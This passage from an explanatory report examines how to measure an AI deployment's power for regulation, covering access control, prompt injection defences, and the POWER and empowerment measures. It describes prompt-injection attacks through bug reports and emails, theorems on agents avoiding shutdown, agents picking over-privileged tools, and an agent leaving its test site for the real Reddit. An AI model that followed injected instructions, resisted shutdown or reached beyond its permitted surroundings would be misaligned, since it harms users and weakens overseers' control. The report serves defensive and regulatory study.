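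The take-grant model is too simple for most real organisations. In the model, a subject who can grant one right can grant every right it holds, and no rule can require a second person's approval. But the model does show that the design of a system's rules partly determines whether an auditor can work out who could acquire which rights. A regulator could reasonably ask developers to use rules that let an auditor do this.

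### From permission to authority

If nobody at B's company ever changes the matrix, the answer to the safety question is no, because the agent will never get permission to write to the live service. But its authority still extends to the live service through the pipeline.

In Miller and Shapiro's example of the difference between permission and authority, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. His authority depends on both who has which permissions and what Alice does. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it could do eventually.

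The distinction comes from Bishop and Snyder (1979), in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, who extended the take-grant model to cover information that reaches people with no right to fetch it. Two of their rules are enough to trace B's authority:

1. If one subject writes to an object and another subject reads it, information can pass from the writer to the reader. The agent writes to the repository and the pipeline reads it, so information can pass from the agent to the pipeline.
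2. If a subject can get information from one place and write to another, it can pass the information on. The pipeline can write to the live service, so the agent's code can end up there.

An algorithm can find such paths in time proportional to the size of the diagram. But Bishop and Snyder were tracking the flow of information, which is often harmless. The same kind of path would exist if the pipeline only copied the agent's text into a log. The path matters in B's case because the live service runs the text as a program.

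Miller and Shapiro call a limit calculated only from the layout of permissions an "arrangement-only" bound. It assumes that every subject might cooperate, so the only possible answers are "no" and "maybe". A "no" is reliable, at least within the model. Knowing how some of the subjects behave often allows a more exact answer than "maybe". For example, knowing that B's pipeline releases everything in the repository changes the "maybe" to a "yes".

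Now suppose that the company requires an engineer to approve each release. The agent can write only to a store of proposed changes, and the pipeline reads only from a store of approved code, which only the engineer can write to. This makes the path longer but does not remove it:

agent → proposed changes → engineer → approved code → pipeline → live service

The arrangement-only answer is "maybe", because the engineer could approve anything the agent proposes. The review reduces B's authority only if the engineer rejects harmful changes. For example, an engineer might catch 95% of them. If the agent makes 20 such attempts, with independent outcomes, and nobody becomes suspicious, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could get a firm "no" by cutting the path, but then the agent's code would never go live.

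A power threshold should therefore count what a deployment can reach, not just the entries in its own row. It might apply, for instance, whenever a path leads from an agent to a critical system without an independent check along the way. To find such paths, an auditor would need to know:

- every subject and object that could be on a path, including services that other companies run
- what rights each subject has, and who can give it more
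- which programs act on what they read, and what they do with it
- which people or programs are supposed to block harmful actions, and how often they succeed

A well-run company should have records of most of this, but it would have to test how often its reviewers succeed. The result would also depend on the agent, since a more capable one may be better at disguising a harmful change. A measure of authority that counts human review as a limit therefore partly depends on capability. The existence of a path also doesn't show how much influence the agent can have through it. Formal measures such as empowerment try to capture something closer to that.

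### The confused deputy

A program with a lot of authority can also use it on behalf of the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

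In Hardy's analysis, the compiler was a "confused deputy" because it had authority from both the user and the company and could not indicate which it was using. With object capabilities, the user would have given the compiler an unforgeable token for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to change the billing file would have had no token for it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) gave the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

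Language-model agents are easy to confuse because they receive both instructions and data as text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, a web page or another document that the agent will read. Suppose B reads bug reports from the public. A stranger who writes one has no permission to change anything at the company, but can change the live service if B follows instructions in the report. Anyone whose text B reads can then use part of B's authority, which an access matrix without a row for those people would not show.

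Common software for building agents does little about the problem by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes an audit of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none of them checks whether the agent is authorised to make each particular call, with its actual recipient or amount. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish what the agent is allowed to do there.

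### Least privilege and limits on combinations

The standard precaution is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Miller and Shapiro, who attribute the rule to the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, say it is unclear whether the rule refers to permission or authority. The difference matters a great deal for B, which has about as few permissions as a coding agent can work with but has authority over a whole live service.

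The minimum access a program needs also depends on its design. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways to copy a file on Unix. *cp* receives the names of two files and has to open them itself, so it needs access to any file the user might name. *cat* can receive two files already open, and then it needs no other access. Similarly, an agent that receives only the document it needs has less power than an agent with a password to the whole archive, even if both write the same summary.

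*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that there may be no single smallest set of permissions for a task. For example, an agent that has to tell a colleague about a delay could use permission to send emails or to edit a shared calendar. Neither permission contains the other, so someone has to decide which would be worse if misused. A threshold that applied to any agent with "more than the least privilege" would need a way to settle such cases.

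In practice, agents usually have far more access than they need. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual way of authorising software online, which grants a whole type of operation, such as transferring money, even when the task is only to transfer $100 to Bob. Some agents also choose more privileged tools than necessary. In a 544-scenario test cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents did so over 30% of the time.

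Some rules limit combinations of permissions instead, because permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The best known is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which says that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

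The most serious prompt injection attacks need all three properties. For a spam email to make an assistant forward its owner's private messages to an attacker, the assistant must read the spam, have access to the messages and be able to send email. Removing any one of these stops the attack. Meta says that an agent that needs all three should not work autonomously, and that a person or some other reliable check must supervise it.

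This rule has all the parts of a power threshold. It counts how many of three kinds of access an agent has and requires supervision when the agent has all three. It can be applied without testing the model's capability. Company safety frameworks and AI laws give no comparable number for access.

The result still depends on whether one counts permission or authority. B can change things, and it processes untrustworthy inputs if it reads bug reports from the public. Someone who looked only at its row in the matrix might conclude that it had no access to sensitive systems and therefore complied. But B can reach those systems through the pipeline, so it has all three properties. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems, which Meta would keep within the rule by filtering its inputs by author.

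The rule is coarse because it treats access to one customer's address the same as access to a power station. Meta warns that an agent can comply with the rule and still cause harm, for instance if a user approves an action without reading the warning, and it describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a finer version for companies that would combine a maximum set of permissions for each role with a list of forbidden combinations.

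Several agents can also have a dangerous combination of permissions that none of them has alone. One agent might read private data and save a summary in a shared folder, and another might use that folder to write emails to customers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) therefore proposes analysing, at the design stage, how permissions combine across all of a company's agents. If a threshold applied to each agent separately, a company could easily avoid it by splitting one powerful agent into several.

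### Tests on language-model agents

Researchers have built software that automatically applies least privilege to agents. Many test their software on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads, and the researchers measure how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent completes its proper task.

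*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the tools the agent may use and the inputs it may give them. If the task is to summarise some emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, the policy might allow messages only to that account. Conventional software then blocks every tool call the policy does not allow.

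The agent may discover partway through that it needs another tool, so the language model can propose a new policy. This is risky, because the proposal may be the result of an attack. A program called a solver therefore compares the policies. If *Allowed*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only if

*Allowed*(*P′*) ⊆ *Allowed*(*P*)

The new policy needs approval if it permits anything that the old one did not. Even if an attacker has fooled the language model, the agent's permissions cannot expand unless someone agrees.

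Shi and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Agent's model | Test | No defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | ASB, a similar benchmark | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | AgentDojo | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | AgentDojo | 4.8% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o completed about as many of its legitimate tasks with Progent as without it, and the other models lost little or nothing. These tests simulated a careless user who approved every policy expansion. When a careful person reviewed the policies for the GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few to approve.

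When evaluating Progent, Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to recommend a particular hotel, because these attacks use only permissions the task requires. *AgentCap* (2026) included both when comparing its own system with Progent, so both systems faced all 949 combinations of task and attack. The omission shows a limit of least privilege, which cannot prevent an agent from misusing access it legitimately needs.

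In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object to letting a language model help set the limits, because this provides no rigorous guarantee. Permissions for online services are nested, with broad ones containing narrower ones. Their system uses this structure and calculates which set to grant by minimising a cost function, so someone has to choose the costs.

In other tests, security measures interfered more with legitimate tasks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that plans which tools a task needs from the user's objective alone, before the agent sees any outside data. This reduced attack success by about 93%, but at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that was not in the plan. With a simpler filter, in which a language model chooses the tools in advance, 6.5% of attacks succeeded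 and task success did not fall. Shi and colleagues had found that the same kind of filter did reduce task success, so the effect probably depends on the model and the set-up.

A low attack success rate can also be misleading, because an agent that can barely do anything is easy to secure. *CapLite* (2026) compares defences for agents that run on small language models. Some defences stopped every attack on certain models, but those agents completed fewer than 10% of their proper tasks.

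The opposite problem arises with better models. In a small trial in the *Least-Privilege Auditing* paper, a newer agent with no defence ignored the hidden instructions in all 20 runs. The attack success rate was zero, but the agent still had permission to do everything the attacker wanted. This matters for a power threshold because the attack success rate depends on the model's behaviour as well as its permissions.

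*Bounded Agents* (2026) assumes that the attacker completely controls the model. For 609 combinations of task and attack, the researchers sent the attacker's tool calls directly to the software that enforces the agent's limits. The result should be the same for a weak model and a strong one, as long as neither can tamper with that software.

*Ajar* (2026) goes further and measures the unnecessary permissions themselves. It submits calls that the agent never made and records which ones the defence would have allowed. One of its two scores, over-privilege leakage, weights each unnecessary call by the harm it could do:

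leakage = (total harm of unnecessary calls allowed) ÷ (total harm of all unnecessary calls)

Suppose a task does not require reading an unrelated file, emailing an outsider or deleting a database, and these actions have harm weights of 1, 4 and 15. A defence that blocks only the deletion lets through 5 of the total weight of 20, so its leakage is 25%. The other score, sufficiency, is the share of necessary calls that the defence lets through. *Ajar* found that neither attack success nor task success could predict leakage.

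Leakage is the closest of these measures to what a power threshold needs, because it describes the deployment's permissions rather than the model's behaviour. Its two weaknesses for this purpose are that someone has to choose the harm weights and that it excludes necessary calls. An agent whose job is to delete databases could therefore score zero and still be very powerful.

### What the bounds leave out

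All of these methods need a clear statement of the task, but people give agents instructions in ordinary language. "Sort out the invoices" might or might not include paying them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that when software derives permissions from such requests, there may be several reasonable interpretations, and that a manipulated request can cover more than the user intended. The survey recommends measuring how many attacks a defence stops, but also how often it blocks legitimate actions and how much work it creates for users, who may stop reading approval requests if there are too many.

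The theory is also of little use for systems that act mainly through people, such as deployment A, the chat assistant. An arrangement-only bound would treat all of A's five million users as possible accomplices, so it could rule out almost nothing. A more exact answer would again require a capability test to measure how useful and persuasive A's advice is. Progent does not help either, because it checks tool calls and does not cover attacks that work only through text.

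Finally, an access matrix describes the rules that software is supposed to enforce. Miller and Shapiro set aside covert channels, which pass information in ways a system's designers did not intend, such as by varying how long a task takes. The model also excludes ordinary flaws and mistakes, including the misconfigurations that have given some AI systems internet access.

One way to find such gaps is to compare the rules with what agents do. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) proposes recording every action and calculating the share that falls outside an agent's assigned role, though no tests have been reported yet. Such records can reveal a flaw only after an agent has used it. Until then, the claim that "no path exists" holds only if the agent doesn't find a flaw, and a more capable agent is more likely to find one.

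## Formal measures of power: average attainable value and empowerment

An access matrix can show that a coding agent has a path to a live service, but not how much the agent could do through it. Two measures from reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error to earn rewards, come closer to measuring this. POWER is how well an agent could pursue many different goals from its current position. Empowerment is how much the agent's actions determine what happens later.

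### States, actions, rewards and discounting

Both measures use a simplified model of an agent and its surroundings, called a Markov decision process. It has these parts:

- A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For deployment B, the coding agent whose changes go live automatically, a state might include the contents of the repository and the current version of the live service.
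- An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as changing a file. The model gives the probability of each state that could follow.
- A *reward* is a number for each state that says how good the state is for a particular goal. A different goal means a different set of rewards.
- The *discount rate*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward counts in full now, γ times as much after one step, γ² times as much after two, and so on.

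With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With γ = 0.99, the total is 100, because later rewards are discounted less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible discounted total. That total is the optimal value of the starting state *s*, written *V*\*(*s*).

### POWER

One common view among philosophers is that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this view into a formula. The optimal value of a state already measures how well an agent could achieve one goal from there, so they averaged it over many goals:

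POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula works as follows:

- *R* is one goal, meaning one set of rewards. Whoever calculates POWER has to choose a probability distribution from which the goals come.
- *V*\*(*s*) is the most that an agent with that goal could earn from state *s*.
- *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer affect it.
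- E is the average over all the goals.
- (1 − γ)/γ converts a total into an average. The weights on future rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the inverse gives an average reward per step. Otherwise the result would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of *k* outcomes, all of them permanent. The reward for each is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An optimal agent goes to the outcome with the highest reward, *M*, and receives *M* at every later step. Then *V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*) = *M*γ/(1 − γ), and POWER is simply the average of *M*. Since all *k* rewards are below *x* with probability *xᵏ*,

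POWER = ∫₀¹ (1 − *xᵏ*) d*x* = *k*/(*k* + 1)

One outcome therefore gives a POWER of 0.50, nine give 0.90 and 99 give 0.99. The lowest value is 0.50 rather than zero because an agent with no choice still gets an average reward. POWER cannot exceed 1, so even a large increase in options barely changes it for an agent that already has many. A threshold near the top of this scale would have to distinguish values such as 0.999 and 0.9999.

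POWER includes access that an agent could obtain as well as access it already has. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose that deployment C, the operations agent with administrator credentials, can give itself access to the payroll database in one step and give it up in one step. With γ = 0.99, taking the access would change its POWER by no more than 0.01. In this respect POWER is closer to authority than to permission. A related method, attainable utility preservation, discourages side effects by measuring an agent's ability to pursue other goals.

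### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the state some number of steps later. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reveals about another, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so the same *k* outcomes give log₂ *k* bits:

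| Permanent outcomes | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 9 | 0.90 | 3.2 bits |
| 99 | 0.99 | 6.6 bits |

Empowerment has no upper limit, and it falls quickly when actions are unreliable. For example, an agent with two buttons that lead to different permanent outcomes has one bit of empowerment and a POWER of 0.67 if the buttons always work. If each button produces the other's outcome 10% of the time, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits, but POWER falls only to 0.63, because the agent still usually gets the outcome it prefers.

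Turner and colleagues prefer POWER, partly because empowerment requires someone to choose how many steps ahead to look. In one of their examples, empowerment changes depending on whether that number is odd or even, so it never settles on one value as the number grows. Empowerment can also miss choices along the way. If an agent passes through one of two intermediate states and ends in one of two final states, it has more control when it can choose the two independently than when the first choice fixes the second. Empowerment is the same in both cases because it depends only on the states available at a single later time. Turner and colleagues accept that a modified version could handle such cases.

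A more serious problem is that neither measure depends on what the options are. Consider an agent that can permanently delete any combination of ten test files in one step. It has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes, so its POWER is 0.999 and its empowerment is 10 bits. Another agent can either delete or keep a country's only population registry. It has two possible outcomes, so its POWER is 0.67 and its empowerment is one bit. Both measures rank the agent with the test files far higher.

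One could correct this in POWER by giving a wider range of rewards to outcomes that matter more. But someone would first have to decide which outcomes matter more, and the ranking would largely reflect that decision.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues developed POWER to study how agents behave. Several researchers had argued that intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals, because power is useful for most goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

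Their main example is a small environment in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. It cannot reverse any of these choices, and the room on the right offers the most options. For any goal that makes going left better, swapping the rewards of the states on the left with those of their counterparts on the right makes going right better. This swap pairs each goal for which left is better with a different goal for which right is better, so going left can never be better for more than half of the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states.

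For example, suppose there are three permanent outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned one to each. There are six ways to do this, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them. If there were 99 outcomes besides shutdown, shutdown would get the highest reward in 1 in 100 arrangements.

Turner and colleagues proved several results of this kind:

- A state with more options has at least as much POWER as one with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards. "More options" here means that the state's options include a relabelled copy of the other state's options.
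- Actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal, provided that the agent cannot reach the same states in some other way.
- Agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to stay forever in any one particular state. Since shutdown is such a state, they tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most goals make it better to stay alive than to run into a ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

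These theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent fully observes the current state and acts optimally. They also require the environment to have certain symmetries, which irregular random events can break. "Most" refers to a count that weights every shuffled version of a goal equally, not to the probability that a developer will build an agent with such a goal.

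Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also show that agents need not seek POWER even when it is available. In one example, an agent can move towards a state with a POWER of 3/4 or one with a POWER of 2/3. The state with more POWER is the better choice for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour.

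The assumption of optimal behaviour is unnecessary. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) considered many kinds of decision-maker, from optimal to random, and found that similar tendencies arise whenever the decision-maker is "retargetable". This roughly means that changing a setting, such as its goal, can easily redirect it towards different outcomes.

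### Objections to the theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results are far too weak to support fears of catastrophe. He distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. A catastrophe would require an agent to pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, and few people want that much power.

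In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a similar distinction and then tests the idea with decision theory. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in a single decision between two, but in a series of decisions Sia is more likely to make choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when Sia takes one. Sia takes the first prize only if it is better than the other nine, which has a probability of one in ten.

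Gallow doubts that this amounts to seeking power in any ordinary sense, though it looks like support for instrumental convergence. If playing Russian roulette leads to further choices and the safe option ends the game, Sia is more likely to play, other things being equal. A preference for having choices is therefore different from a preference for survival. Gallow also finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or technology.

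One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems themselves is that they mostly concern shutdown. The theorems might help explain why an agent that already wanted to disempower humanity would resist attempts to stop it, but they give little reason to think that an agent would want to do so.

Another objection replaces the shutdown state with an imaginary Dreamland, a large network of connected states in which the agent does harmless things, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there, so developers could avoid the danger just by giving agents a Dreamland to enter. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the reply that a sophisticated agent would realise that all these states are much the same. But if so, we can't count states to predict what an agent will do.

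Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own goal, not on shuffled versions of it. Most people would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of these two outcomes on paper does not mean that such a person could easily have turned out to prefer robbery. Training might similarly make some goals much more likely than others.

Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They agree that developers try to specify good goals, so the shuffled versions are not equally likely in practice, but they reply that it may still be hard to find goals that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems cannot settle this disagreement because they do not model training. Turner and Tadepalli's result applies to a much wider range of decision-makers, including trained ones, but settling the disagreement would still require evidence about which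 goals real training produces.

### Whether the objections affect the measure

A power threshold does not require anyone to settle whether agents seek power, since it would also limit the damage from ordinary malfunctions.

However, some of these objections also apply to POWER. Under the same assumptions, an agent in Dreamland that could choose any of 99 permanent ways to count sheep would have a POWER of 0.99, although it could not affect anyone. A company could raise or lower its official score by adding or removing trivial states from the model.

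Gallow also questions the usual definitions. If power is the ability to achieve one's goals easily, then it is useful by definition, but what counts as power depends on the agent's goals, and one agent's gain need not be anyone else's loss. If power is the number of available options, more of it is not always better, because choosing takes effort and having more options may cause resentment. Thorstad similarly notes that an agent with more POWER might simply be better able to benefit humanity or save the whales.

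POWER therefore measures an agent's power *to* do things, whereas regulators worry mainly about power *over* people and what they depend on. The two often go together, as when an agent controls an electricity grid. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

### An estimate for language-model agents

Calculating either measure exactly requires a model of every state the agent could reach, which is impractical for something as varied as a website. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead estimates *effective* empowerment from records of what an agent did. This measure uses the agent's actual behaviour, whereas ordinary empowerment assumes that the agent acts to have as much influence as possible.

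Their method has four steps:

1. They record many runs. From each they take a current state, the agent's action in it, and a state that the agent reached later. The number of steps in between is random, and the discount rate sets how large it tends to be.
2. Software converts the text of each state and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. They train two predictors to pick out the real later state from a group that also contains later states from other runs. One predictor receives only the current state, and the other also receives the action.
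4. They subtract the score of the predictor without the action from the score of the one with it, and average the result over many samples.

The difference approximates

log₂ [*P*(later state | current state, action) ÷ *P*(later state | current state)]

For example, suppose an agent reaches a certain page 10% of the time overall but 40% of the time after clicking a particular link. Whenever the agent clicks that link and then reaches the page, the click contributes log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

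Song and colleagues first tested the method on two text games small enough for them to calculate the right answer by counting. In one, an agent moves around a grid with boxes in it, and in the other it solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by moving disks between rods. The typical error was 0.06 bits in the grid game and 0.16 bits in the puzzle. An agent trapped by fixed boxes had very low empowerment, and an agent that could push the boxes aside had more.

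The method is meant to recognise the same state when it is described in different words, which simple counting cannot do. In one comparison with reworded descriptions, its errors were much smaller than those of counting. But in another test, on the reworded Tower of Hanoi, it gave an average of 0.025 bits, against a correct value of 0.295. A simpler approach, in which a language model was given a definition of empowerment and scored each state, gave results 10 to 25 times too high.

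### Empowerment and task performance

Song and colleagues then studied four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out realistic tasks. They compared empowerment with reward, which was higher when an agent completed more tasks in fewer steps. Empowerment and reward were positively correlated on the imitation versions of GitLab, Reddit and a shop's administration pages, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, though each rests on only four models. They found no clear relationship on the shopping site, possibly because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than moving around the site.

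Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was 0.39. Correlations for simpler measures, such as how varied the visited pages were, did not exceed 0.16. The models included GPT-4o and o3, which are much weaker than current agents, and none of the OpenAI models completed more than about 17% of its tasks on any site, so it is unclear whether the relationship holds for agents that succeed most of the time.

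One of the exceptions is particularly relevant to a power threshold. Qwen2.5-32B did badly on the Reddit tasks but had fairly high empowerment. In about 40% of its runs, it had left the imitation site, most often for the real Reddit. This made the estimate misleading for Song and colleagues, who wanted to measure capability. Someone measuring power would want to know that the agent had gone beyond its intended surroundings, but the estimate rose because the pages were more varied, and would presumably have risen in the same way if the extra pages had been harmless.

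In a test of customer-service agents, variety more clearly distorted the empowerment estimates. Among three versions of Qwen2.5 handling airline requests, the larger ones had both higher empowerment and higher reward. On retail requests, where all three failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment. They invented many invalid calls to the company's software, and the different error messages these produced counted as influence.

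### The login experiment

Song and colleagues also tested whether empowerment rises when an agent gains access. They removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages, so an agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in during 137 of 182 runs.

The average estimated empowerment was 0.268 bits for entering valid login details and −0.094 bits for entering invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative figure comes from approximation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a correct username achieves nothing without the right password. The estimator was given no information about the importance of logging in. Song and colleagues suggest that developers could use such estimates to notice when an agent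 gains control of something, without listing every dangerous action in advance.

Every agent in the experiment could reach the same password page, but some never got in. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 of its runs, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20. An auditor who checked only access to the page would have rated all the agents equally, even though they differed in whether they could use what they found.

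An agent's effective empowerment depends on how it is prompted and how much it remembers. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting in the text games, the agent had the same moves available, but its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember three previous steps instead of none raised its empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. If a threshold used this measure, a company could cross it by improving a prompt, without giving the agent any new access.

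### Measuring the position or the agent

POWER avoids this problem because it assumes an optimal agent, so replacing a weak model with a strong one does not change POWER if the surroundings stay the same. The same assumption means that POWER can greatly overstate what a real agent could do. In an example from Turner and colleagues, there is a policy under which a person picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that this person has the power to win.

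Deployment A, the chat assistant with five million users, raises the same difficulty. Some series of messages might persuade an official to do something disastrous. An optimal agent would know which messages to send, so A's POWER would be very high if the model of its surroundings included its readers and almost zero if it left them out. Empowerment estimates do not solve this either, since Song and colleagues say that their measure does not capture indirect influence over what others believe and decide.

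Turner and colleagues therefore define another version of POWER for agents with limited knowledge. Instead of the optimal policy for each goal, it uses the best policy that the agent knows. In their example there are five possible outcomes, but two of them require the agent to find one particular action among an astronomical number. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the results are:

- 0.50 for an agent that acts at random
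- 0.75 for an agent that can reach the three easy outcomes
- 0.83 for an agent that can reach all five

The last two figures come from the formula *k*/(*k* + 1), with *k* = 3 and *k* = 5. This version is more realistic, but the agent's power grows as it learns, even if nobody changes its access. The table compares all the versions.

| Measure | How the agent acts | Effect of a more skilful model | What someone must choose |
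|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Optimally for each goal | None | Goals, states, discount rate |
| POWER with limited knowledge | By the best policy it knows | Usually rises | Goals, states, discount rate |
| Maximum empowerment | With the greatest possible influence | None | States, number of steps |
| Effective empowerment | As it did in recorded runs | Usually rises | Tasks, states, discount rate |

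Effective empowerment can also understate an agent's power, which is a drawback for a threshold. If C holds administrator credentials but never uses them in the recorded runs, they add nothing to its score. An agent that always does the same thing in a given state has zero effective empowerment in that state, because knowing the state is already enough to predict its action. An agent that always deleted a national registry when it could would therefore score zero in those states.

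A developer could also get a low score by testing the agent on tasks that need little access. The other measures in the table do not depend on which tasks the developer records, so they are better for finding out what might go wrong, while effective empowerment is better for monitoring an agent already in use.

### Whether either could supply a legal number

A law that set a limit of, say, 0.95 POWER or 8 bits of empowerment would have to specify how to calculate that quantity, because the result depends heavily on choices with no obviously correct option.

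One choice in measuring POWER is which goals to include. Turner and colleagues note that if the only goal is to be in the shutdown state, shutdown has the maximum possible POWER. Treating all outcomes alike avoids such extremes but brings back the ranking that puts ten test files above a national registry.

The choice of states can matter just as much. C can spend up to $50,000 a day. If the model records each day's spending in whole dollars, C has 50,001 possible amounts, or 15.6 bits of empowerment. If it records cents, C has about five million, or 22.3 bits. Raising the daily limit tenfold to $500,000 would add only 3.3 bits, half as much as switching from dollars to cents. An access matrix has the same problem.

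The time horizon can determine whether a measure includes the most important effects. Suppose that B's pipeline takes 30 steps to release a change. Empowerment measured ten steps ahead would then leave out the live service. POWER has no sharp cut-off, but it gives what happens after the release a share γ³⁰ of its total weight, which is 4% when γ = 0.9 and 74% when γ = 0.99. A company that wanted a low score would have a reason to argue for the lower γ.

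There may be no single correct ranking of deployments by power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that agents have reason to seek power, but argues that their options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing more about their goals. For instance, write access to a popular app is more useful than a large budget for spreading a message, but less useful for buying computers. Turner and colleagues' theorem ranks two sets of options only if one contains a copy of the other.

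These measures are also difficult to calculate in practice. Turner and colleagues provide software that calculates POWER, but only for small environments without random events. Effective empowerment is easier to estimate, and doing so for WebArena added about 5% to the cost of running the agents. But the estimate requires many recorded runs, and it may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect without an exact answer for comparison.

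Neither measure could therefore supply a general legal limit. A regulator might be able to use one to test every company's agents in the same simulation, such as an imitation office with fixed states, goals and time limits, much as safety agencies crash cars into standard barriers. But the score would describe an agent's power in the imitation office, and a company's real systems might be connected very differently.

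Some comparisons do not depend on these disputed choices. If a company gives an agent a new tool and changes nothing else, the agent can still do everything it could do before. Its optimal value cannot fall for any goal, so its POWER cannot fall, whatever distribution of goals and discount rate the regulator chooses. For the same reason, maximum empowerment cannot fall. A rule could therefore require a review whenever a company adds to an agent's options, much as Progent does for an agent's permissions. To decide which additions are large enough to matter, a regulator would still need to know what the new options affect.

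## Resources and reach: how much a system can commit and how many it can affect

POWER and empowerment depend on how someone models an agent's surroundings. But a company can partly measure a deployment's resources and reach from ordinary business records, without testing the AI system.

### What to count

Six quantities cover most of what matters:

| Quantity | What to count | Period | Where the data would come from |
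|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Money the deployment can spend or promise without a person's approval | Per day, plus all outstanding commitments | Bank and card limits, purchasing software, contracts |
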